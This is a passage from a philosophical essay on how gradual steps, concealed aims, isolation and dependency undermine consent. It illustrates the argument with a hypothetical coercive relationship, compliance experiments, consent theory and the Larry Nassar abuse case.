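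An experiment on cheating by David Welsh and colleagues, published in *The Slippery Slope* (2015), comes closer to testing gradual change itself. People solved problems over three rounds and could cheat to earn more. For one group, the pay per problem rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. The other group had nothing to gain by cheating until the last round, when they too could earn $2.50 per problem. About 60% of the first group cheated in the last round, compared with about 30% of the second.

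The first group also had two earlier chances to cheat, so the difference could come from practice rather than from the gradual rise in pay. A group that could earn $2.50 in every round would help separate these explanations. But the result still suggests that people can drift into worse behaviour without anyone leading them. Mark may have drifted this way too if he had no plan at the first dinner.

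### Consistency, normality and investment

Small steps could make later agreement more likely in at least three ways, and they call for different kinds of help.

People may want to be consistent with what they have already done. In 1979, Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir tested Freedman and Fraser's version of this idea by telephoning people to ask for a 25-minute interview. When this was the first request, 45% agreed. The figure was 64% among people who had already given a five-minute interview without pay, but only 33% among those who had been offered $1.50 for the short interview. Presumably those people could tell themselves that they had done it for the money, so they didn't take it as evidence of what sort of person they were.

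If that is right, consistency explains some cases of gradual influence better than others. Molko gave up his first evening without any reward, and might have concluded that he cared about the group's ideals. Clare moved in with Mark partly because the rent was lower, a reason unrelated to her character. Groomers who offer gifts give the child another reason to comply, but may also weaken the child's wish to be consistent.

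Age also matters. Eisenberg and colleagues (1987) asked children to give up one of their prize coupons for poor children, and a day or two later asked them to do a dull job for children in hospital instead of playing. The first request made ten- and eleven-year-olds clearly more willing to do the job, but made no difference to five- and six-year-olds. Wanting to be consistent is therefore unlikely to be the main reason very young children comply with a groomer.

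A second mechanism is a shifting sense of what is normal. Burger and Caputo suggest that people compare a new price with the first one they heard and accept it if it isn't too much higher. In a study by Wang, Brownstein and Katzev, people who had agreed to give a charity $1.50 were then asked to raise the total to $2, and 40.5% agreed. When the starting point was $1, only 18.9% agreed to go up to $2, and when it was 50 cents, 10.8% did. Of the people asked for $2 straight away, 26.3% gave it. The small increase may therefore have raised agreement, though each group had fewer than forty people. Larger increases appeared to lower it.

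Burger and Caputo found the same tendency when they pooled the five studies in which the cost rose by at least half. Compliance was 27.6% after the low-ball and 35.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Large increases may fail because they seem abnormal, or because people realise someone is trying to trick them. Nobody had directly tested which explanation was right.

The third mechanism is investment. In a study published in 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave some buyers of theatre season tickets an unexpected discount. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price went to about four plays on average, and those with a discount went to just over three. The money was gone whether or not they went, but spending more seems to have made the full-price buyers keener to use their tickets. Clare may feel similarly about the two years she has given to Mark.

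She could also still lose things, such as her home. These are the exit costs Zablocki described, and it is reasonable for her to consider them. A friend who tells her to forget the past two years may help her stop thinking about what she has already given up, but she would still need somewhere to live.

If Clare continues because she wants to be consistent, hearing that she is allowed to change her mind may help. If her sense of normal has shifted, she needs to see how other couples live. If she has invested too much to leave, she may already know that her life is strange but still need money and a place to stay. All three may be true at once, and the experiments don't show how much each matters in a real relationship.

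### An illustration with numbers

Suppose Mark's possible demands on Clare run from 0, her life before she met him, to 100, her life two years later. She refuses any demand more than 10 above what seems normal to her at the time. At their first dinner, she would refuse a demand of 100, and also one of 20.

Instead he asks for 10, and she agrees. If each step she accepts becomes her new normal, he can ask for 20 next, then 30, and reach 100 on his tenth request. If her sense of normal moves only halfway to each accepted step, it is at 5 after the first request, so he can ask for at most 15 next. Each later request can be only 5 higher than the last, and he needs nineteen requests to reach 100.

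More generally, if her sense of normal moves a fraction *f* of the way to each accepted step, then

largest acceptable request number *n* = 10 + 10*f*(*n* − 1)

Suppose Clare also has a fixed limit of 30, which she will not exceed however normal a request seems. The table shows how long Mark takes to reach 100 without the limit, and when the limit would stop him.

| How far normal moves after each step | Requests needed to reach 100 | Request that a limit of 30 would stop |
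|---|---|---|
| All the way | 10 | 4th |
| Halfway | 19 | 6th |
| A quarter of the way | 37 | 10th |
| Not at all | He never gets above 10 | None goes that high |

A friend who still judges from 0 will object at the second step, whether Mark asks for 20 or 15. She may be no more cautious than Clare, since both refuse anything more than 10 above what they consider normal. But only Clare's sense of normal has shifted, so each may think the other is unreasonable. A fixed limit works without a friend because Clare measures it from where she started. In real life, such a limit might be a rule that she always keeps her own bank account.

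Real influence is less orderly than this. Mark can't know that Clare's threshold is exactly 10, so he has to judge it from her reactions, as the groomer does in Elliott's feedback loop. Her sense of normal might also move back towards 0 during a week with her sister.

People sometimes refuse small requests too. If Clare had a 90% chance of accepting each one, and a single refusal ended the process, she would accept all ten only about 35% of the time. With nineteen requests, the figure would be about 14%. A longer sequence makes each step easier to accept but also gives her more chances to refuse.

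### How much small steps explain

The evidence suggests that agreeing to one request can make someone more likely to agree to another, particularly if the second is only slightly larger, but not that small enough steps can get almost anyone to agree to anything. The average effects are modest, and many people refuse. Most of Milgram's participants stopped before the end, and most guests at the Unification Church's workshops never joined.

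The experiments may underestimate the effect of small steps in a relationship. In most of them, a stranger makes one or two requests, and the person has little to lose by refusing. Mark had two years, and Clare loved him. But affection, false information, fear and reliance on someone for a home could each make a person agree even without small steps, and they probably explain much of the agreement that small steps alone cannot.

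Clare's earlier agreements may have helped to produce the later ones, so the six together are weaker evidence that she wanted the life she ended up with than six independent agreements would be. They are still some evidence, because if two-step experiments are any guide, most people who agree to the larger request would have agreed to it without the smaller one.

### Why gradualness is not the wrong

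Teachers, trainers and therapists also work in small steps. A teacher introduces fractions before algebra, and a trainer may take a beginner from barely running for a minute to running for half an hour in a few months. In exposure therapy, a woman who is afraid of spiders might start by looking at a photograph, then sit in a room with a spider in a jar, and eventually hold one, which she would have refused to do on the first day. The therapist has changed what seems tolerable to her by waiting until she could manage each step before suggesting the next, and has done nothing wrong. So something other than gradualness must make Mark's conduct wrong.

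The small steps may have made things worse for Clare by keeping her from noticing how far she had come. If so, the objection is to hiding where she was going, not to the small steps themselves. The patient came just as far in small steps, but she knew from the start that they led to a spider in her hand.

Mark's conduct would hardly have been better if he had moved faster. Suppose he had persuaded Clare in a single weekend to move in, hand over her wages and stop speaking to her sister, by lying to her about all three. He would still have wronged her, even though the change was not gradual.

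Small steps can even protect people. A patient who finds the spider in the jar too frightening can stop there, before the therapist puts it in her hand. Clare had several chances to stop too, but they protected her less if she didn't know what she was being led towards, or if by then she would have lost too much by refusing.

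## Concealed destination: why agreeing to each step is not agreeing to the whole

Suppose Mark already knew at the first dinner how he wanted Clare to be living in two years' time, and kept quiet because he expected her to leave if he told her. Many people would say that she never agreed to that life, whatever else she agreed to. Spelled out, their reaction is an argument:

1. A person's consent covers only what she understands herself to be agreeing to.
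2. Mark was aiming at a life in which he controlled Clare's money, movements and company. He expected this to change her answer, and he hid it.
3. Clare therefore never consented to his leading her into that life. At most, she consented to the separate steps.
4. Mark needed her consent, because her money, movements and company are hers to decide about.
5. He therefore wronged her.

If this is right, Clare's ability to decide was intact. She can say that she agreed to everything Mark asked but never agreed to what he was doing. She doesn't have to conclude that she was incapable of consenting, which is the harm Rees and Ichikawa call agential demotion.

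### How much she has to understand

The first premise, read literally, would invalidate nearly all consent. A patient can agree to an operation without knowing how the anaesthetic works, so the argument needs an account of which kinds of ignorance invalidate consent.

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that ignorance matters to consent when it concerns a deal-breaker, a feature that would make the person unwilling to go ahead, all things considered. The paper argues against the common view that misleading someone about things like one's job or romantic intentions to get them into bed is only a minor wrong. In one example, Victoria wants to sleep only with someone who shares her love of peace and nature. Chloe was in a war zone as a soldier but tells Victoria she was there as a humanitarian, and they sleep together. Dougherty concludes that Victoria did not validly consent,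 and that Chloe therefore did something seriously wrong.

Dougherty supports this with a case about a dog. A flat owner loathes chihuahuas. Aisha has one but says it is a Great Dane, and the owner gives her the key. Aisha can't defend herself by saying that the owner agreed to let in her dog, because the owner agreed to a Great Dane. This is still true if she lied just in case, without knowing how the owner felt about chihuahuas. By the same reasoning, Mark didn't have to be certain that Clare would refuse.

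The dog was already a chihuahua when Aisha got the key, but the life Mark had in mind was two years away, so someone might reply that he hid nothing about the dinner itself. Dougherty considers a similar reply about false promises of marriage. A man who promises marriage is also reporting what he intends now, so if he doesn't mean it, he is lying about the present. Mark made no promise, but he already had his plan. Clare thought she was having dinner with a man who wanted to get to know her, and that was at best half true.

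Mark also mostly kept silent. Silence deceives when the other person would expect to be told if there were anything to tell. Dougherty's readers don't know the colour of the author's eyes, but Dougherty hasn't deceived them, because they wouldn't expect to be told. On a first date, Clare might not expect a man to tell her his hopes for the next two years. But when Mark asks her to pay her wages into his account, she would certainly expect him to mention that he means to decide what she may buy. His silence therefore became more deceptive as his requests grew.

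### Whether this condemns too much

Dougherty's reasoning is hard to limit to sex. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, objects that it makes any deception about a deal-breaker invalidate consent, even though deception does much to smooth social life. On Dougherty's view, a man who lends his neighbour a ladder only because she pretended to admire his roses hasn't validly consented to lend it.

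The view applies even when nobody deceives anyone. Dougherty imagines Candace storing antique skis in Courtney's basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney didn't validly consent, and adds that Candace is blameless because she had no way of knowing.

Bromwich and Millum think ordinary life would be impossibly demanding if any unknown deal-breaker could void consent. When a patient seems confused after a head injury, his doctor has to check that he is capable of deciding before she acts on his agreement. Two near-strangers about to spend the night together would have a similar duty to check, and might need an hour to go through their voting records, their television habits and the insults they used at school. Bromwich and Millum add that people who hold this view confuse violation with regret.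 A man may wish he had refused because the night turned out to be meaningless, but that doesn't show that anyone wronged him.

Bromwich and Millum's own explanation depends on what the other party knows. Yadira could get fifty dollars from Dashawn by threatening to humiliate him online, or by telling him the money is for refugee children and then keeping it. They think the lie controls his decision just as the threat would, and that agreement obtained that way is not voluntary. Consent therefore fails when one person deceptively hides a fact that they have reason to think would decide the other's choice. Candace doesn't control Courtney's decision, because she knows no more about the skis than Courtney does, but Mark does control Clare's if he has a plan and misleads her about it.

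Even on this version, a small lie can invalidate consent. Bromwich and Millum hold that a woman invalidates a man's consent to sex if she feigns interest in his favourite band, knowing that he would otherwise refuse. They are answering Neil Manson, who thinks that deception defeats consent only if it concerns a strong deal-breaker, one the person would mind unless her life or character were very different. They reply that a woman whose lover lied about being married will not feel better on hearing that she might easily not have cared. Manson's view seems closer to how most people judge white lies, but Clare's case doesn't depend on who is right, because she would have to be a very different woman not to mind losing contact with her sister and control of her wages.

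### What each yes allowed

Another explanation, from Tilton and Ichikawa's *Not What I Agreed To* (2021), is that in many cases of deception the consent is valid, but it is consent to something other than what happens. The flat owner validly agreed to a Great Dane, but not to a chihuahua. People seldom state every condition when they say yes, so convention supplies the rest. A woman who agrees to a kiss on her doorstep after a first date has agreed to a kiss on the lips, even though neither person mentioned lips. Someone with unusual conditions has to state them.

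If this is correct, Mark's conduct looks worse even when each step is considered separately. Clare shared her phone's location after a frightening walk home. As ordinarily understood, that allowed Mark to check that she was safe, but not to find out whether she had been to see her sister. She let him manage her wages because he was better with money, which allowed him to pay the rent but not to forbid her to buy a coat. If he did these other things, he used her agreement to one thing as cover for another, and she could complain of that even if he had never had a plan.

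She also wouldn't have to prove that she would have refused. Tilton and Ichikawa describe a man who secretly breaks an agreement with his partner about contraception. She later finds out and doesn't mind. They think he still violated her consent, because she had agreed to something else.

Group conventions can make it harder to say what someone has agreed to. Perhaps everyone in Mark's discussion group takes it for granted that a woman who moves in with a man hands over her earnings permanently. Tilton and Ichikawa accept that even an unjust convention can affect what a yes means. But Mark knew that Clare was new and didn't share this understanding, so he could hardly claim that her words meant what an established member's would have meant.

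The first premise is easier to defend in a revised form. Consent covers what a person's words allow, given what each party can expect the other to understand. It may fail altogether if one party deceptively hides something he has reason to think would change the other's mind.

### Which description would have changed her answer

Clare would have left if Mark had described her future life at the first dinner. That matters, but it doesn't settle whether he tricked her, because a description of a good life can also put people off. Suppose a woman tells a man of twenty-two, on their first date, that he will marry her, move to her home town and spend his forties looking after her father. He might well leave. If he later does all this gladly, nobody has tricked him, even if she half expected it.

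Tilton and Ichikawa give an example that helps explain why. Janet would never sleep with a registered Republican. Ted is registered as one, but he shares her politics. His vote matters most in his state's Republican primary, where he supports the most liberal candidate. Janet would refuse him if she learned only that he was registered as a Republican, but not if she learned everything.

A fairer test is therefore what Clare would have said if she had known both the arrangements and the reasons for them. The fuller story makes the young man's future more attractive, because it includes his love for his wife and his fondness for her father. It makes Clare's future worse, because she would learn that Mark wanted her wages in his account so that she couldn't leave, and her sister out of the way so that nobody would object.

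### Four kinds of undisclosed destination

People often end up living in ways they would once have refused, and usually nobody has hidden anything from them. Whether they have a complaint against whoever influenced them depends on what that party knew and when.

| The destination was | Example | Was it hidden from the other person? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the start | Mark plans Clare's future at the first dinner and says nothing | Yes, throughout |
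| Unknown to everyone | Two friends start a café that slowly takes over both their lives | No |
| Disclosed only in outline | A woman joins the army without knowing where it will send her | No, if the outline was honest |
| Formed along the way | Mark wants only the next concession, until he notices where they are heading | Yes, once he notices and keeps quiet |

The café's owners are in the same position as Candace and Courtney. Philosophers can argue about whether each validly consented to so much work, but neither controlled the other by withholding something. If one is miserable, they need to change the arrangement, but neither has to apologise for starting it.

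An outline can be enough for consent because people can knowingly accept a risk. Tilton and Ichikawa quote Hallie Liberto's case of a woman who has sex knowing there is a small chance of pregnancy, and becomes pregnant. She would have refused if she had known this would happen, yet she "consents to the gamble". The soldier has likewise agreed to let the army send her to places she may hate. But agreeing to an outline covers only certain kinds of surprise. Her commanding officer can't justify ordering her to clean his house at weekends by saying she knew army life was hard.

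The most difficult case, and perhaps the most common, is one in which the destination forms along the way. Suppose Mark had no plan at first. He liked being consulted about Clare's spending and disliked her sister, so he asked for a little more each time. In the first months he had no destination to disclose. By the end of the first year he may have realised that he was angry whenever Clare made up her own mind, and that he felt safer when she had no money. From then on he had something to disclose, and every request he made without disclosing it relied on her not knowing.

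An honest start doesn't excuse what follows. Tilton and Ichikawa vary their contraception example so that the man means to keep the agreement when he makes it, but later changes his mind without telling his partner. They regard the violation as the same as in the original example. If Mark agreed to manage Clare's wages on her behalf and gradually came to manage them against her wishes, his sincerity in the first month makes little difference to her.

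Mark may also have avoided noticing what his requests added up to. Dougherty counts a person as culpable for recklessly taking an excessive risk of doing wrong, as well as for doing wrong intentionally. Someone who keeps asking his partner for concessions without considering their combined effect may be taking such a risk. But if Mark didn't see where his requests were leading, and couldn't reasonably have been expected to, he concealed nothing. Clare would be no freer in that case, so a hidden destination can't fully explain what is wrong with her situation.

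### Changes that nobody can foresee

Mark might defend himself by saying that Clare could never have understood her future life in advance, so there was no point in describing it. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work gives this kind of defence some support. She argues that certain experiences are transformative, meaning that they teach people something they could not have learned any other way and may also change what they want.

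Eating a durian has only the first of these effects. The Philosophers' Magazine's *the problem of transformative experience* explains that some people find the fruit sweet and delicious, while others think it smells of rotting flesh. Someone who has never tried one can't tell by imagining it how she will react. Parenthood has both effects. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives it as Paul's central example, and nobody can anticipate what being a parent will be like before having a child. If a woman can't imagine life as a parent, and would judge it by different values once she was living it, she can't choose it simply by comparing how each future would feel.

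This is a real problem about how to choose, but it doesn't excuse Mark. A couple deciding to have a child lack knowledge that nobody could give them, though their own parents can tell them about the broken nights and the cost, and they can ask as many questions as they like. Clare didn't know Mark's intention, which he could have told her in a sentence. She could also have refused without knowing how it would feel to live without her sister, just as someone can decline a durian because of the smell.

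A similar dispute concerns psychotherapy combined with psychedelic drugs, which can change a patient's outlook and priorities in ways that are hard to imagine beforehand. Some ethicists doubt that patients can give informed consent to such treatment. Others reply that patients know enough if they know that they want their present state to change and that the treatment often changes it. Even if the doubters are right, a doctor who concealed the possibility of such changes would act worse than one who admitted that she couldn't describe them.

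Mark could still insist that if Clare had known his plan, she would have rejected it out of prejudice before giving the life a fair trial. A member of the Unification Church gave David Molko a similar reason for concealing the group's name. People may reject some good lives too quickly, but preventing an expected refusal doesn't settle whether it would have been prejudiced. If Mark thinks the life has merits that Clare would miss, he can describe them along with his plan.

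### A ladder, a secret teaching, a courtship and a surprise

A therapist who treats a fear of spiders by exposure can write out the whole series of steps at the first session. The patient can agree to the series even though she would refuse the last step that day, because agreeing to become someone who could hold a spider is different from agreeing to hold one now. So it can be permissible to lead a person to do what she would have refused at the outset, provided she agreed to the change itself. The therapist still needs her consent to each step when it arrives, including the last. If she had never seen the whole series, her consent to each step would not have amounted to consent to the series.

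A religion that reveals its teachings by grade can't tell newcomers all of them at the start. Suppose an order announces that it has seven grades, and that members learn the secrets of each only on reaching it. A newcomer knows that some teachings are being kept from her, so she is taking a gamble much as the soldier is. That seems acceptable if the secrets are doctrines about the soul, but much less so if members of the fifth grade have to give up their savings or their families, since by then she will have spent years on the first four. The order could tell her what it will eventually ask of her without revealing what it teaches. Some people may also find a doctrine reason enough not to belong, but someone who joins an order with secret teachings can expect a few of them to surprise her.

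Courtship often involves concealment. Dougherty agrees with Sarah Buss that it is often best to hide one's love until the other person returns it. A man may hope on the first date to marry and say nothing for a year. This is innocent partly because everyone knows dating may lead to marriage, and partly because he must eventually propose in plain words. The woman can then say no to the whole plan, though refusing after a year is harder than refusing a second date. Mark never had to propose the life he wanted, because it was already in place by the time Clare could have seen it whole. If she approved of it later, that would be the first time she had judged it as a whole.

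A friend who throws a surprise party conceals the destination on purpose and may tell several lies on the way. Usually the guest of honour would have come anyway, so the lies hide no deal-breaker. If she has told her friends that she hates surprises, they wrong her, but not very much, because she loses one evening and can go home. Dougherty says that how wrong it is to violate a right depends on how much it matters to people to control what the right covers. Control over where they live, whom they see and what they do with their wages matters much more to people than control over one evening.

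### Where telling her would not have been enough

If concealment were the only thing wrong with what Mark did, he could have fixed it by being frank. Suppose he tells Clare over the first dinner that he will want her wages and her phone's location, and that in time he will want her to stop calling her sister. If she leaves, no harm is done. But suppose she is lonely and rather dazzled, and says yes.

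Clare can't complain that Mark tricked her. But people can normally withdraw consent, so her agreement doesn't settle what he may do later. In Dougherty's example, a customer who has let a hairdresser touch her hair can change her mind halfway through the haircut. If Clare asks for her wages back in June, Mark can't use her agreement in January as a reason to refuse, even if he announced at the start that he would. A man who warns a woman on the first evening that he will frighten her whenever she disobeys has hidden nothing, but he still has no right to frighten her.

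Rees and Ichikawa give reasons to think that someone who is frank about his intentions and makes no threats may still wrong the other person. In their example, the professor, Gregory, could have told his student Taylor that he wanted a short, secret affair and did not intend to leave his wife. They stipulate that such a student need not be misled, and they still think he wrongs her, though they are less sure why. They suggest several explanations. A teacher has special duties of care towards his students, and people who become intimate acquire further duties towards each other. It may also wrong someone to engineer a situation that one has excellent reason to believe she will later regret, and be right to regret.

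The first of these reasons applies to Mark only if helping to run the discussion group gave him some responsibility for its newcomers. The others apply more directly. He became intimate with Clare, and he had every reason to expect that a woman in her twenties would one day regret losing her sister and her independence. The appeal to regret needs some limit, because a friend who helps someone book a miserable holiday hasn't wronged her, even if she rightly regrets going. Mark's case is different because he would be creating the situation for his own benefit, and Clare would find it hard to get out.

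Disclosure changes nothing for a child, who cannot validly consent anyway. With adults, the timing of disclosure matters too. Molko, for example, learned the church's name only after he had spent days among its members. Disclosure is most useful to someone who can still talk it over with people she trusts and act on what she decides. If Mark first explained his intentions after two years, when Clare had no money of her own and no longer spoke to her sister, she would know what she was agreeing to but would have much less power to refuse.

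## Isolation and dependency: losing outside checks and the means to leave

After two years with Mark, Clare might have serious doubts about her life and still be unable to do much about them. Her sister could have told her that the doubts were reasonable, but she and Clare no longer speak. Clare also has no money of her own to leave with. Either loss alone can keep a person where she is. A woman with savings may stay because nobody has suggested to her that anything is wrong, while another may have friends who all urge her to go but nowhere else to sleep.

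### Harm to a person's judgement

Leydon-Hardy (2021), in *Predatory Grooming and Epistemic Infringement*, argues that grooming harms people as knowers, quite apart from the exploitation it leads to. She calls this harm epistemic infringement. In Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Predatory Grooming and Epistemology with Lauren Leydon-Hardy* (2023), a podcast interview, she describes its four main features:

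1. It happens within a relationship, such as that of doctor and patient, although the victim can also be a group.
2. It is systematic, so one lie, or one attempt to make someone doubt her own eyes, does not count.
3. It works by breaking the norms that keep that kind of relationship healthy.
4. It harms a person's general ability to form and trust her own judgements, and not only one of her beliefs.

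The last feature is the most distinctive. If Mark persuades Clare that her sister envies her, an affectionate letter from her sister might correct that one false belief. But if he persuades her that she is hopeless at judging people, she will distrust her own reading of the letter too.

In Leydon-Hardy's main example, a professor offers to pay for a student to attend a conference she could not otherwise afford. He asks her not to tell her colleagues who is paying. She says the secrecy makes her a little uncomfortable. He acts hurt that she could think him capable of anything improper, and withdraws the offer. The student has now lost the trip and perhaps damaged a relationship that matters to her career. While she is still blaming herself, he says they should move on and suggests they write a paper together.

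The student was right to be uneasy, and the professor has punished her for it. The next time she feels uneasy, she will remember the punishment and probably keep quiet. Keeping quiet also limits what she can find out, because if she never mentions the secrecy, nobody will ask her what the professor wants, and she may stop asking herself.

The professor is adjusting to the student's reactions, as in Elliott's feedback loop. But a friend could quickly undo much of the effect by telling her that the request was odd and that she should trust her instinct. Secrecy is useful to him because it prevents that conversation. A child who can't tell anyone about abuse has only her abuser to help her understand it. The actress Eliza Dushku has recalled that a man who abused her on a film set when she was a child called it their secret.

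### How Nassar's patients reasoned

Larry Nassar, the doctor of the American women's gymnastics team, abused hundreds of girls and young women from the early 1990s until 2016, nearly always while pretending to treat them. Many of them were children, so consent is not in question. Their testimony shows how someone who knows what abuse is can fail to recognise it when it happens to her.

Rachael Denhollander was fifteen when she first saw Larry Nassar. She writes in Guideposts, a Christian magazine, that she and her mother had both been abused as children and had discussed the risk before she joined a gymnastics team. Her mother was in the room during the first appointment. Denhollander also knew of a legitimate therapy that sounded something like what Nassar was doing, and she decided that his treatment must be normal.

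Leydon-Hardy reconstructs her reasoning from her statement in court. In outline, it went as follows:

1. He has clearly done this to many other girls.
2. If it were abuse, some of them would have told someone.
3. If they had told someone, that person would have stopped him.
4. Nobody has stopped him.
5. So this is not abuse, and I am wrong to think it might be.

ThinkProgress' *The first woman to publicly accuse Larry Nassar of sexual abuse* quotes her telling the court what she had concluded: "This must be medical treatment. The problem must be me."

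The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise was true. Some numbers, which are purely illustrative, show where the argument fails. Suppose Denhollander had started out thinking that abuse and treatment were equally likely. Let *s* be the chance that an abusive doctor with so many patients would have lost his job by then, and assume that an innocent one would have kept his. Then, given that Nassar still had his job,

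chance that it is abuse = (1 − *s*) ÷ (2 − *s*)

If *s* is 95%, the chance of abuse falls from 50% to about 5%, and her conclusion is sensible. If *s* is 20%, the chance falls only to about 44%.

The chance that a complaint would stop Nassar was evidently low. *The Constellation of Factors Underlying Larry Nassar's Abuse of Athletes* (McPhee and Dowden, 2018), an independent investigation, describes reports to coaches, trainers and other adults over more than twenty years, none of which stopped him. The local police investigated him in 2004, and his university in 2014. Denhollander thought too well of the adults around her. She could have corrected this mistake if she had met one girl whose complaint had led to nothing.

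Talking to other patients often made things worse. McPhee and Dowden found that when gymnasts learned that Nassar had done the same thing to their teammates, they reassured one another that it must be fine. Each girl took the others' silence as evidence, but if they were all silent for that reason, extra silent patients added little evidence. Some were also reassured by having a parent in the room. One told herself that her mother would have spoken up if anything had looked strange, and only later realised that Nassar had been blocking her mother's view.

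So the people a target talks to need to include someone who can see what is going on and whose opinion doesn't depend on the same assurances as hers. If Clare asks the other women in Mark's discussion group whether it is normal to hand over her wages, and they have all done it, she will find their answer comforting but learn little from it.

The survivors gave these accounts years later, often in a courtroom where they had heard one another speak, so the reasoning they described may be tidier than it was at the time. A frightened fifteen-year-old may have felt mostly confusion and worked out the reasoning only later. Even if so, she had the idea of abuse at the time.

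Leydon-Hardy therefore distinguishes her subject from what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice. *Are you gaslighting me?* quotes Fricker's definition, on which this injustice occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in understanding her own experience. A secretary in the 1950s whose employer kept touching her didn't have the phrase "sexual harassment" for what he was doing, and might have thought of it as flirting or her own bad luck. Teaching her the phrase would have helped. Denhollander already had the word she needed, but argued that it didn't apply to her.

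Both problems can affect the same group of people, because some of Nassar's victims were too young to have a clear concept of abuse. But the problems need different remedies. Lessons about grooming teach the missing concept, but they do less for someone who has attended them and believes that her own doctor, coach or boyfriend is an exception. *Are you gaslighting me?* makes a similar point about gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own perceptions. Someone who knows the word can at least name what is happening, but she may not be completely immune.

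### Broken norms or exploited trust

In *A New Epistemic Theory of Grooming*, Sanders proposes that grooming works by building trust and exploiting it, and thinks Leydon-Hardy's emphasis on broken norms is a mistake. Sanders first tries to improve the norm account by saying that a groomer breaks the norms of his role while exploiting what the target expects from someone in that role. A patient, for instance, expects her doctor to tell her the truth about a treatment. But Sanders argues that even this version leaves out groomers who break no social norms.

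Sanders describes two kinds of trust: an unquestioning attitude, which puts certain beliefs beyond active scrutiny, and the belief that someone cares about one's interests. Nassar's patients seem to have had both. One patient thought she was never supposed to question him because he was a doctor, and another "truly believed he had my best interest at heart". Some trained under a coach they described as cruel, and saw Nassar as the adult who stood up to him on their behalf.

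Nassar's case doesn't show which of the two theories is right, because he also broke the norms of medicine. A better test would be a groomer who behaves impeccably until the last moment. Suppose Peter befriends Ruth, an 80-year-old widow, because he wants her house. For three years he visits every Sunday, mends her gate and remembers her birthday. Then he tells her he is in trouble, and she signs the house over to him. Until that day he has done nothing a good friend wouldn't do, but according to the trust theory he has been grooming her since the first Sunday.

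Leydon-Hardy could reply that Peter was breaking a norm all along, because people shouldn't befriend someone for their house. That seems right, but it makes the two theories hard to tell apart. The norm he broke is against cultivating trust to exploit it, which is very close to what Sanders says grooming is.

The opposite case is a person who breaks norms without gaining trust. Suppose the professor humiliates his student every week and contradicts everything she says. She is sure he doesn't care about her, but after a year she no longer believes she can judge her own work. He has harmed her as a knower, just as Leydon-Hardy describes, and Sanders's theory has more trouble explaining how. Still, few people would say he had groomed her. Trust therefore seems to explain grooming better, though broken norms may better explain a wider class of harms. Leydon-Hardy treats grooming as one example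 among several, and a 2025 paper of hers listed on PhilPeople applies the idea of infringement to propaganda.

The norm theory also depends on which norms count. If everyone in Mark's group thinks a man should manage his girlfriend's wages, Mark is following the local norms. Leydon-Hardy means only norms that are legitimate and healthy for the relationship, which excludes this one. But then we can't use the theory to judge whether Mark infringed a norm until we decide which norms are healthy, and people who disagree about Mark will probably disagree about that too.

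### Outsiders unheard and outsiders distrusted

Sanders connects the trust theory with the work of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who in 2020 distinguished epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. A person in an epistemic bubble doesn't hear from outsiders, perhaps by accident, while someone in an echo chamber can hear them but isn't persuaded because she has learned to distrust them.

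When Clare stopped phoning her sister, she lost her sister's opinion, which is what happens in a bubble. One long phone call might restore it. But if Mark has also told Clare that her sister is jealous and will try to break them up, the call may backfire, because when her sister says Clare should leave him, Mark will seem to have been right about her. David Molko's meeting with his parents made no difference for the same reason. A friend who still compares Clare's life with how it was at the start can help only while Clare can take her seriously.

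Trinea Gonczar had been Nassar's patient since childhood, and her lawyer estimated that he had abused her about 800 times. According to Michigan Radio's *What Have You Done?*, nobody kept his accusers from her. She knew that women had accused him in 2004 and 2014, but both times the authorities believed him and she trusted him more. When Denhollander accused him publicly in 2016, Gonczar felt sorry for him. Her view changed gradually over more than a year, after the police found child abuse images at his home and old memories came back to her in therapy. She finally made up her mind during an evening with other survivors, when she heard the story of a woman named Kyle Stephens, long after much of the evidence had become public.

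Stephens herself was isolated in a different way. At twelve, she told her parents that Nassar, a close family friend, had been abusing her for six years. They confronted him and brought him to the house to talk to her. In Michigan Radio's *The Reckoning*, she recalls him telling her that no one should ever do such a thing, and that if anyone did, she should tell someone. Leydon-Hardy observes that he was speaking to her exactly as a caring adult should, so he looked like one to her parents.

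Stephens's parents decided that she had lied, according to Public Radio East's *Nassar Testimony Brings One Sexual Abuse Survivor Sadness* (2018). FOX 47 News reported that she later said in court that Nassar had "wedged himself between myself, and my family". CBS News' *Victims Confront Nassar In Court* adds that the abuse and her parents' denial left her feeling brainwashed. Nassar had taught her parents to distrust her, which isolated her as effectively as teaching her to distrust them would have, even though she saw them every day. Counting the people a target is in touch with would therefore miss some of the worst isolation.

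### Why dependency weakens refusal

*When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (2026), a study of romance scams on dating sites, describes participants who recognised signs of deception and carried on anyway. One of them, Mahi, knew that something was wrong but ignored it out of love and "great dependence". Another, Arman, stopped acting on suspicions because the scammer answered every question by threatening to end the relationship. The threat worked because Arman couldn't bear the loss, but it was hardly coercion in the usual sense, since anyone is entitled to end a relationship.

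No threat is needed if the target can work out the danger for herself. Suppose Mark says mildly that he would rather Clare didn't take a job across town. If she had her own flat and salary, ignoring him might only lead to an awkward evening. But she lives in his flat on money from an account he manages, and nearly everyone she knows belongs to his group, so she has to consider what would happen if he were really upset. He may not realise she is doing this, and she may turn the job down without finding out how he would have reacted.

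The effects of dependency vary with what she relies on him for. Without money, she can't pay for a train or a deposit. Losing her home is more urgent, because she will need somewhere to sleep that night. If she relies on him for affection, the effect may be slower and harder to notice, because she has a reason to interpret his actions charitably. If the group's work is what makes her life seem worthwhile, that sense of meaning is perhaps the hardest thing to replace.

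It also matters that Mark supplies all of these. For most people, the employer, landlord, partner and friends are different people, so someone who falls out with her landlord still has her salary and a friend's sofa. When one person fills all four roles, a quarrel with him puts everything at risk and leaves nobody to help. He then largely controls the exit costs that Zablocki described.

Dependency can affect judgement too. Denhollander disliked Nassar's treatments but went back because no other doctor had taken her injuries seriously. Many of the gymnasts had given up most of their childhood for the sport, and McPhee and Dowden write that they learned not to make trouble. Concluding that the team doctor was an abuser would have endangered years of a girl's work. That gave her a strong motive to accept an innocent explanation, and isolation removed the people who might have questioned it.

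### Domination

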